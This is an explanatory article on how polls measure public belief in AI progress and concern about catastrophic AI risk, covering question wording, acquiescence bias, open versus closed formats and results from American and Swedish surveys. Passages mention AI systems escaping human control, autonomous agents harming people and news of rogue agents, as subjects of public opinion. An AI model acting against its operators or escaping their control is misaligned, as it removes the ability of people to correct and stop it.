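# Why publics accept AI capability trends yet discount catastrophic AI risk

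## What does it mean to discount a catastrophic risk, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI), through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death, permanent human disempowerment or extinction. Pollsters now ask the public about it fairly often, mostly in North America and Europe. Most people say that AI is advancing fast, and by autumn 2026 most Americans also said they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Yet far fewer call such a catastrophe likely, mention it unprompted, or rank it among their most important issues. People discount the risk when they give it less weight in judgement, feeling or priority than their belief in fast AI progress might suggest. The term doesn't imply a mistake, since someone may discount a danger after carefully examining the case for it and finding that case weak.

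Risk perception research, the field closest to this puzzle, studies why lay people's judgements of danger differ from the risks that specialists calculate, usually for hazards such as nuclear power, new foods and climate change. Its method is harder to apply to AI because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, so nobody can simply call a low public estimate wrong. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, urged pollsters to draw on the field and judged the polls available at the time "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how people think about AI risks.

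### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people cause harm with AI's help, as when a group without the skill to make a dangerous pathogen gets that skill from an AI model. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. People distinguish between the two when a poll asks them to choose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey of American adults, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The same poll's question on whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" covers both risks, so the answers don't show which one a respondent had in mind.

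Survey questions also bundle different outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them answered 5% or more. Headline writers in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, omitting disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the survey specified no mechanism for extinction. Katja Grace, who co-led the work, replied that it is worth having at least one survey on whether researchers see the risk as a concern. Both have a point, because a question without a mechanism can detect general unease but gives little idea of what respondents expect to happen. Lay respondents also have fewer mechanisms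 in mind than researchers do.

### Five things that headlines merge

Belief in capability is a view of what AI can do, now or later, not whether AI is safe. Concern is how worried people say they are when a survey names the danger. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports this kind of measure. Perceived likelihood is the chance people give to an outcome, in words or as a percentage. An unprompted measure uses an open question, such as "What could end humanity?", to see whether people mention AI without a reminder. Salience is how high an issue ranks among those a person thinks about or votes on.

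News reports sometimes confuse how likely people think a risk is with how worried they are about it. In September 2026, a Politico poll asked Americans about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the results in terms of likelihood. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described the same poll in terms of fear, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) made the opposite substitution. Quinnipiac had found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned, which the article restated as 73% who "believe there is a risk". The share who believe there is a risk may be even higher, since some of the people who told Quinnipiac they were "not so concerned"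 presumably think there is a small one.

Health researchers have measured how far such answers differ. *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, a study in Hong Kong, found that people's judgements of the probability of catching flu correlated at 0.64 with their feeling of being at risk, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked people identically. The measures are related, but not closely enough to substitute one for the other safely. AI surveys rarely ask about feelings. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, in which 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe about AI, 4% about their emotions and 7% about their behaviour.

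### One respondent, five headlines

Ruth, an invented American voter, answers five questions one after another. The last column gives the headline an editor might write if the whole country answered as she does.

| Measure | Question | Ruth's answer | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in capability | Is AI advancing quickly? | Yes, very | Public sees AI racing ahead |
| Concern | How concerned are you that AI could cause human extinction? | Somewhat concerned | Whole nation worried about extinction by AI |
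| Perceived likelihood | What is the chance that it will, this century? | 2% | Nobody expects AI to end humanity |
| Unprompted mention | What could end humanity? | Nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic | AI missing from list of feared threats |
| Salience | Which issue decides your vote? | Prices | Voters shrug at AI |

Ruth has not contradicted herself. A 2% chance that everyone dies justifies some concern, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. If she puts nuclear war at 5%, and climate change and a pandemic at 3% each, AI ranks fourth, and she named only three risks. If the candidates she can vote for differ on prices but hold similar positions on AI, her concern about extinction gives her no reason to prefer one of them.

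If Ruth had answered 60% instead of 2%, it would need explaining if she also said she was "not concerned at all", or if she voted based on prices in a race where one candidate had a serious plan for AI and the other had none. Her actual answers count as discounting in the sense used here, because she believes in fast progress but gives the danger little weight. Whether she gives it too little depends on whether 2% is a sensible estimate, which none of the five questions tests.

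### How the format of a question moves the answer

Many polls ask whether people agree with a statement, but some respondents agree with nearly anything, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), measured it with 53 questions across six surveys in the United States and China. They randomly gave each respondent either the original statement ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its negation, then compared the share of respondents in each group whose answers implied the belief. The two figures should match if there is no bias, but on most questions they differed, and the original wording sometimes overstated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

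Hill and Roberts propose giving half the sample a statement and the other half its negation, then averaging the share who agree with the first and the share who disagree with the second. If *b* is the true share of believers and *a* is the effect of acquiescence, these shares are *b* + *a* and *b* − *a*. Their average is *b*, provided that acquiescence is equally strong for both statements. If 30% agree that AI will probably wipe out humanity and only 14% disagree that it probably will not, the estimate is 22%, with 8 points of acquiescence. Acquiescence distorts estimates of rare beliefs the most. If 3% of people truly hold a view and another 8% agree out of habit, nearly three-quarters of the apparent believers do not hold it.

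Asking people to choose from a list of issues causes a different problem. After the 2008 presidential election, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% of Americans picked the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it was one of five options, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. In the open version, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. A list that includes AI therefore reminds people of it. If people may pick only three issues, someone who would have put AI fourth is counted the same as someone who has never thought about it. The result also depends on the other options, since splitting "the economy" into prices, jobs and housing gives people two more alternatives to AI. Order matters too, because people filling in a form tend to choose options near the top of a list, while people on the telephone tend to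 choose those they heard last.

Open questions avoid these prompts, but people skip them more often. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains that typing an answer takes more effort than ticking one. Respondents are also much more likely to mention a topic if they have just answered closed questions about it, so Pew usually puts its open questions near the start. A mention of AI at the end of a long AI survey is therefore very weak evidence that the respondent would have raised it unprompted.

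Open and closed questions can even reverse an order. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, described one set of open answers in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Among Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high, 17% wrote about loss of control and 11% about misuse. Quinnipiac's forced choice put misuse well ahead. The populations and dates differ, so format may not be the whole reason, but anyone who wants to know which danger the public fears more will get a different answer from each poll. (The largest group in Pew's open answers, 27%, wrote about neither. They feared the erosion of human abilities and relationships.)

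Answers also depend on the time period a question covers. One long-running YouGov question, charted by Our World in Data (2026), asks Americans whether robots will *ever* surpass human intelligence. If a disaster has a constant 0.1% chance of happening each year, it has about a 1% chance of happening within a decade and about 9.5% within a century, and given unlimited time it becomes practically certain. The same person can therefore answer "yes" to "ever" and "very unlikely" to "in the next ten years" without contradiction. Most people do adjust for the time period when the event is familiar. In *Touching beliefs*, a study of how to collect probabilities on touchscreens, respondents put the average chance of going to market at 70% within two days and 84% within two weeks. But about 9% gave inconsistent answers even about this familiar activity.

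When researchers ask for the probability of an unlikely event and let people give any number from 0 to 100, answers cluster at 50. Fischhoff (1999) traced this cluster to people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, and found that it disappeared when the scale showed explicit options. These answers can distort the mean. If 80 people out of 100 say 1% and the other 20 say 50% because they don't know, the mean is 10.8%, while the median is 1%. Numerical probabilities seem to help when people interpret someone else's forecast. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 participants that found less of the fifty-fifty pattern with numerical probabilities than with verbal ones.

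When people estimate very small probabilities, the response scale may distort their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5%. When it asked again in odds, after showing examples of rare events, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Either the odds format or the examples could have caused the drop, which is too large to be plausibly explained by a change in opinion.

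Finally, pollsters decide whether to let people decline to take a side. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) offered both a middle answer and "not sure" on AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. The middle answer drew 31% and "not sure" 13%, so 44% of adults chose something other than positive or negative. Without those options, most of them would have had to pick a side or skip the question. Reporters can produce the same distortion by leaving out the middle answer. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would make the public look pessimistic by two to one.

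### Answers made up on the spot, and who gives them

Several of these effects arise partly from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers that people make up on the spot because they had no opinion before being asked. Hill and Roberts mention this as one explanation of acquiescence, since people who do not know what to say fall back on "agree". Questions about AI are likely to produce such answers. Yam reports that 95% of American adults have heard at least a little about AI, but that a third said they were not sure whether it would harm or benefit them personally. She compares them to undecided voters. Some unknown part of the 35% who told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned" about human survival may be in the same position, having met the idea a few seconds earlier and chosen a moderate reply. Such a reply can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what the person will later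 say or do.

Researchers can detect some of this with a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different wordings or texts so that differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to what they read. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't make the respondents representative of the country. For that, pollsters need a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and Pew recruits its online panel by post from randomly chosen addresses. With about 1,000 respondents, chance alone can put a result near 50% off by up to about 3 points in either direction, and problems with wording can add further error.

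Opt-in panels, which anyone can join through an advert or a website, are cheaper and far more common. Of 112 AI studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online with some adjustment to match the population, and 43% recruited online with none. Opt-in polls can forecast elections respectably, but they measure rare opinions badly because some panel members answer at random, or say yes to everything, to collect a reward. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question on its own panel, 3% agreed. In an earlier test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. If a tenth of young adults in an opt-in poll call human extinction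 by AI certain, many of those answers may be equally unreliable.

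## Do people believe that AI is becoming more capable?

Most real respondents seem to agree with Ruth, the invented voter, that AI is advancing very quickly, but their views on what it can do today and how far it will eventually go are more mixed. Americans widely accept that AI is improving quickly, and most rate it at least as good as humans at research. More of them still rate it worse than humans than rate it better at driving and at giving medical or financial advice. Well under half expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and in Sweden fewer than a third expect it ever to do all jobs as well as humans. The first half of the puzzle therefore holds in that people accept that AI is improving, but far fewer expect it to reach these higher levels of capability.

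### What AI can do now

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does particular tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who say "worse" has fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that decline was offset by a rise in "about as well", while the share who say "better" barely changed. Opinion on hiring recommendations did not change. Homework help is the only task for which the share who say "better" rose, and only from 26% to 29%. For every task in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys, Americans are still more likely to say that AI does worse than people than that it does better.

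Those shifts are small given how much the technology changed over the three years, but they occurred as the public became more hostile to AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. If respondents had marked AI down on everything because they disliked it, their ratings of its competence would have fallen instead of rising slightly.

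Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got a result more favourable to AI when it surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov in November and December 2025. About 75% of them rated AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. This differs from Gallup's result partly because "about as good" counts towards the 75% but not towards a comparison of "better" with "worse". If 45% of people say AI is worse at some task, 40% about as good and 15% better, three times as many say worse as say better, yet 55% say AI is at least as good as a human.

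People's answers also depend on which task they are asked about. Most respondents probably take "research" to mean looking things up, which many have seen AI do. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% of American adults said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. This was the most common activity on the poll's list. Presumably far fewer people have ridden in a car driven by AI, so answers about driving are based more on what people have heard.

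People answer questions about intelligence in general more cautiously than the one about research. When YouGov asked 2,177 American adult citizens in February and March 2026 whether any technology would become more intelligent than people, 19% said this had already happened, 46% said it was likely to happen eventually and 23% said it was unlikely. YouGov also reports that the share of Americans who rate computers as more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022. That share may have started very low, though, and the 19% suggests that this is still a minority view. Respondents also had to interpret "intelligent" for themselves, and may have been thinking of arithmetic, common sense or something else.

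Pollsters ask whether people trust AI or feel comfortable with it more often than they ask how capable people think it is, and answers about trust or comfort can be a poor guide to beliefs about capability. In Quinnipiac's March poll, interviewers asked people to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14% wanted a human alone and 81% wanted both. Wanting both is sensible, since a less accurate reader can still catch some of the mistakes that a more accurate one makes. Someone who insists on a human doctor may therefore fully accept that the machine is better.

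The same caution applies to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults conducted in June 2026. It found that 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for healthcare tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Americans were also split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' outcomes. The question about outcomes comes closer to measuring belief in capability, but the answer also depends on what people expect hospitals and insurers to do with the technology.

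### How fast it is changing

In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Democrats (58%) were somewhat more likely than Republicans (51%) to say "faster", and women (56%) more likely than men (45%). The share saying "faster" was between 49% and 54% in every generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers, but 42% among people born before 1946, 14% of whom gave no answer.

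These answers measure how AI's pace compares with what people expected. Someone who expected a revolution and saw one would say "about as fast", and so would someone who expected very little and noticed very little. The share of Americans who think AI is advancing fast could therefore be higher or lower than 51%. The 8% is more informative because it shows that few Americans think AI has advanced more slowly than they expected, and this group is small in every party and generation in the poll.

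By their own account, then, about half of Americans had underestimated AI. Their current forecasts may still be too low, especially because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Or they may have raised their expectations after being surprised. The March poll didn't ask for forecasts, so it can't show which is true.

### How far it will go by 2030

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where they carried out the research. In August 2026 they asked both groups mostly the same questions. One set covered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional. They were asked to judge only whether it would be technically possible, regardless of what companies chose to do with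 it.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but their forecasts differed much more. 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. YouGov found a much weaker version of the same pattern. People who had ever worked in the technology industry were barely more likely than Americans in general to say that a technology was already more intelligent than people (20% against 19%), but more of them thought it likely to happen eventually (54% against 46%).

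The survey's method affects how far the 39% can be relied on. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, explains that the 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel, and that only half of them answered for 2030 while the rest answered for 2027. The public could choose "don't know", and the researchers excluded these answers, which made up 12% to 21% depending on the question, from the percentages. If the Nobel question was typical, only about 31% to 34% of everyone asked said that AI would be capable of such a discovery by 2030. The 1,334 staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question.

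Opinion may also be changing. When the polling company repeated the questions with 7,613 American adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39% in August. This was the largest change on any item, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise of that size in samples this large. A single one-month rise doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason to give the date when quoting the August figure.

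Sacher and colleagues point to experience to explain why the two groups differ so much about the future when they agree about the present. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. People who have watched a tool do most of a task will find it easier to imagine the tool doing the rest. Another possible reason is that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and their livelihoods then depend on it. A comparison at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

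In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public's expectations are also higher than the 39% makes them look. On average, employed Americans thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time, compared with 75% among the staff. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model. For the median member of the public, the answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, roughly double what Americans are used to. The staff's answers implied 17.1%. Park notes that beliefs about time saved contributed more to this difference than any other factor in the model. Nobody in the survey forecast growth directly, so these growth figures depend on Anthropic's model as well as on the answers.

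The public also expects people to use AI less than experts do. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the American public expected generative AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, and experts gave a higher figure. Experts also expected 30% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2040, while the public expected 20%. Yet 64% of the public thought that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The public's lower forecasts of AI use therefore don't imply that people see little to fear from it.

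### What Swedes expect, and when

The American surveys mostly cover developments only up to 2030. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedes about developments without setting a time limit. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 completed questionnaires, online or on paper, between June and October 2024. For each of six developments, respondents said whether AI would lead to it, and those who said yes chose a time period. The table gives percentages of those who answered, about 940 people for each item.

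| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within 10 years | Expect it in more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% | 4.1% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | 3.7% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
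| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

Medical breakthroughs are the only development that a majority of the Swedish respondents expect. This is compatible with the divided American answers on healthcare, because a person can expect AI to help discover new drugs and still not want it to make diagnoses. The response rate was 25.4%, so people interested in AI may be overrepresented. The survey is also two years old, and Swedish opinion may have changed since.

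In the last two rows, more Swedes expect uncontrollable superintelligence than expect AI to ever do all jobs as well as humans, although a machine intelligent enough to escape human control ought to be able to do what humans do. The gap is 5.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one Swede in twenty must expect the first while denying the second. The actual share could be much higher, because many people who expect the second may not expect the first.

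Adding up the time periods makes the answers look less confused. Within ten years, more Swedes expect AI that does all jobs (13.1%) than uncontrollable superintelligence (9.5%), as one would predict. Within twenty years, the figures are almost equal, at 22.9% and 23.2%. Nearly all the reversal comes from people who put superintelligence more than twenty years away. Many Swedes seem to think that superintelligence could happen in a remote future, where almost anything is possible, but that no machine will ever do every job.

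The wording probably explains much of that refusal. "All types of jobs" includes nurses, priests and plumbers, so a respondent who can't imagine a machine replacing a priest has to answer no, however capable she expects computers to become. Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues recall that the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but put the same chance for full automation of all occupations at 2116, 69 years later, though the two milestones sound nearly identical. The 28% in the Swedish survey believe in complete automation of work, which is a much stronger claim than human-level AI, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 28% of people believe in human-level AI.

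Two other explanations are possible. Films have made uncontrollable machines a familiar story but offer no comparable image of full automation of work, so uncontrollable machines may come to mind more easily. Respondents also had to choose between "will" and "will not", with no "perhaps" option, so some probably gave answers without holding a real opinion. The wording better explains why the reversal is concentrated among the most distant dates, but the survey wasn't designed to test any of the three explanations.

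Swedes don't seem to base their views on losing control of AI on how capable they expect it to become. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They classed 47% of respondents as optimistic and 42% as ambivalent, while the remaining 11% expected little from AI, good or bad. One of the two statistical criteria favoured four groups over three, so the exact boundaries are partly a modelling choice. An optimist had a 96% chance of predicting medical breakthroughs and an 11% chance of predicting uncontrollable superintelligence. For an ambivalent respondent, the chances were 81% and 65%.

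Among Swedes who thought superintelligence would arrive, those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to choose slightly later dates. The correlation was only 0.14, and self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a test, but the result doesn't support the idea that people see the danger as distant only because they know little about AI.

### How the expectations compare with AI in late 2026

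The majority who were optimistic about AI in medicine and science could cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. The researchers behind it received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry while Swedes were still filling in the questionnaire. Americans who doubt that AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could reply that the prize went to people, who had chosen the problem and built the system. Sacher and colleagues asked whether AI could match a skilled professional at making such a discovery, whereas AlphaFold shows only that AI can be essential to one.

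The public's view of driving looks more dated. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) counts driving among the jobs highly exposed to robots already available. It estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the American economy, though mostly in limited settings. Those limits may explain some of the disagreement with Gallup's respondents. A vehicle that drives well in one city counts as a working robot, but a person comparing it with human drivers may be thinking of a country road in the snow.

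The Swedes who said machines will never be able to do every job have a stronger case about the near future. In 2026, robots could still do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in highly controlled surroundings. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. At that rate, the quarter of physical tasks they still can't do would take about 34 years to halve. But "never" is a much stronger claim than "not soon", and the rate could change. Sacher and colleagues mention that future AI models might build their own successors, which could speed up progress considerably.

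Price limits the use of robots even more than ability does. Robots are cheaper than human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. People therefore see far fewer robots than the technology would allow, and those who judge AI by what they see around them may reasonably conclude that progress in the physical world is slow.

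Pollsters have asked far more about AI's ability to do everyday work than about the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. An AI system doesn't need nursing or plumbing skills to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a system that its operators can't stop might do great damage through computers alone. Being confident that robots will never replace nurses is therefore no reason to dismiss either danger. A person who tells Gallup that AI now gives medical advice about as well as a doctor may still doubt that it could escape control.

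## How likely, worrying and important do people find an AI catastrophe?

As of late 2026, most Americans say they are worried about where AI could lead, but they seem to discount the danger when judging how likely a catastrophe is and how important AI is compared with other issues. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The two polls differ in wording, date and sample, so the exact gap between their figures means little.

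### Concern when a pollster names the danger

Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned, the most common of the four answers, with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Even if everyone who said "somewhat" made up a moderate answer on the spot, that would still leave more than a third of adults who were very concerned. When interviewers asked whether misuse or autonomous AI agents concerned people more, only 2% volunteered that AI would do no harm to humanity.

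Other polls that month also found widespread worry, though about outcomes that need not be catastrophic. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean one death or billions. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This matches Quinnipiac's 73% only by coincidence. Serious harm to society could include mass unemployment, and a person can think companies careless without expecting anyone to die.

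YouGov has the longest series, having asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In that first month, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), then 45% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

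Concern in spring 2026 was therefore higher than in 2024 but about the same as in April 2023, although AI had become far more capable in the meantime. The share who were "not sure" also grew, from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in spring 2026. Among people who took a position, concern rose from 48% to 54%, a modest increase for such a long period.

Quinnipiac's figure is 28 points higher than YouGov's from the spring. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion, since almost everyone gave Quinnipiac an answer. Among people who took a position, the figures are 74% and 54%, a gap of 20 points. Quinnipiac's wording was milder, because something that "could potentially threaten" human survival might not end it. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone, and some people may not like telling a stranger that the end of humanity doesn't bother them. It also released its results nearly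 six months after YouGov's survey, following a summer of news about rogue AI agents. We can't tell from the two polls how much each of these differences contributed.

YouGov tested whether the order of its questions was producing the concern about extinction. In its first poll, of 20,810 adults in April 2023, it asked about extinction after a question on a proposed pause in AI development. That question quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov moved the pause question later, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race. One in ten said so, but 46% were concerned, the same share as in the first poll.

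The second poll also found that people become more concerned when they read about a specific cause. Before it mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about nuclear extinction should also be concerned about extinction in general, but at least 23% of respondents expressed only the first concern. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a specific event above a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is that they hadn't thought of nuclear weapons until the poll mentioned them. If so, part of the concern that people express about AI also comes from being reminded of it.

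People can be concerned about AI without saying they are scared of it. In its spring 2026 survey, YouGov let people tick any feelings they had about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". In the same sample, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, so at least 22% of adults had that concern but didn't tick "scared". Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that half of Americans were worried about AI in a separate August 2026 survey, and that the share who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

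### Extinction compared with AI's other harms

The same YouGov survey asked about 15 other things that might result from AI, showing each respondent a random ten of them. Most respondents were very concerned about deepfakes, meaning misleading video and audio (63%), a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%), political propaganda (56%) and the erosion of privacy (54%). Fewer were very concerned about the loss of human jobs (45%) and the creation of harmful weapons (44%). The reinforcement of social biases ranked lowest of the 15 at 37%, which is still more than twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

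That order makes sense if people weigh a harm partly by how likely it is. Deepfakes already exist, and a person can be very concerned about them while thinking extinction is very unlikely. Anthropic's late-2025 survey also found fear of less extreme harms, with more than half of Americans afraid of losing their jobs and their independent thinking.

Two of YouGov's items, harmful weapons and a decline of human oversight, are closely related to catastrophic AI risk but don't mention it directly. The first is a form of misuse, and the second could be an early stage of losing control. Many more people were very concerned about each of these than about the end of the human race. A respondent may see how AI could help someone build a weapon, or how managers could stop checking its decisions, and still not believe that either would lead to everybody's death. People may therefore mainly doubt the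 last steps towards catastrophe, although YouGov didn't ask about those steps.

Clearer Thinking studied how worried people in the United States were about 16 possible problems with AI, and the suffering of AI systems worried them least by a clear margin. Respondents distinguish between dangers, so their lower concern about extinction is probably a real difference in opinion.

### How likely people think it is

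The September 2026 Politico poll asked 2,064 American adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, which the newspaper rounded up to "about two-thirds". Excluding the moderate answers leaves 37%.

The Argument's poll found 27% about three and a half months earlier. The two results are compatible, because "likely" usually means more than a 50% chance, while many people would call a 10% chance of human extinction a significant risk. Someone who believes in a 10% chance could truthfully be among the 63% but not the 27%. The Argument also polled only registered voters.

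A condition in the question can raise the figure further. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI would very likely cause significant harm to humanity if people developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who sees an 80% chance of such harm without safeguards, but only a 10% chance that developers will leave them out, would put the chance of both at 8%. Significant harm to humanity is also a much broader outcome than extinction. The result gives some indication of how much people value safeguards, but is very weak evidence of whether they expect a catastrophe.

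The time period also matters. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* covers a Yahoo/YouGov poll under the headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity "one day". In April 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, and 51% thought it was at least somewhat likely to end within a millennium. Many people who call extinction by AI likely may therefore be thinking of a time long after their deaths.

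Fewer surveys ask for a numerical answer. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Either could be called the public's typical view, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether Americans take the danger seriously. Someone who answers 15% would presumably tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, yet it would be strange to say that this person dismisses the risk. The figures are old, however, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experience with odds suggests that a different response scale could have produced a much lower median.

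People's concern about a possible cause of human extinction often doesn't match how likely they think it is. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race and 46% were concerned about this, but among the nine causes, AI ranked fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood. More people thought an asteroid likely to wipe out humanity than thought AI was, yet fewer were concerned about an asteroid (37%), presumably because many expect one eventually but not soon. For an "act of God", 62% thought extinction at least somewhat likely and 42% were concerned. Some believers may accept such an end, or even hope for it.

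### AI among other causes of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, uses an open question to ask Americans to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". An answer counts as mentioning AI if it includes AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if it only includes "technology". The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

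The organisation warns against taking the 34% at face value. It recruits about 300 people for each survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some don't take the questions seriously, and some contradict themselves. People who earn money from online studies may also read more about AI than other Americans. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, provided that Prolific attracts a similar mix of people each time. With samples of this size, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The rise from 24% to 34% is less likely to be chance, because if opinion had not changed, random samples of 300 would differ by that much in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

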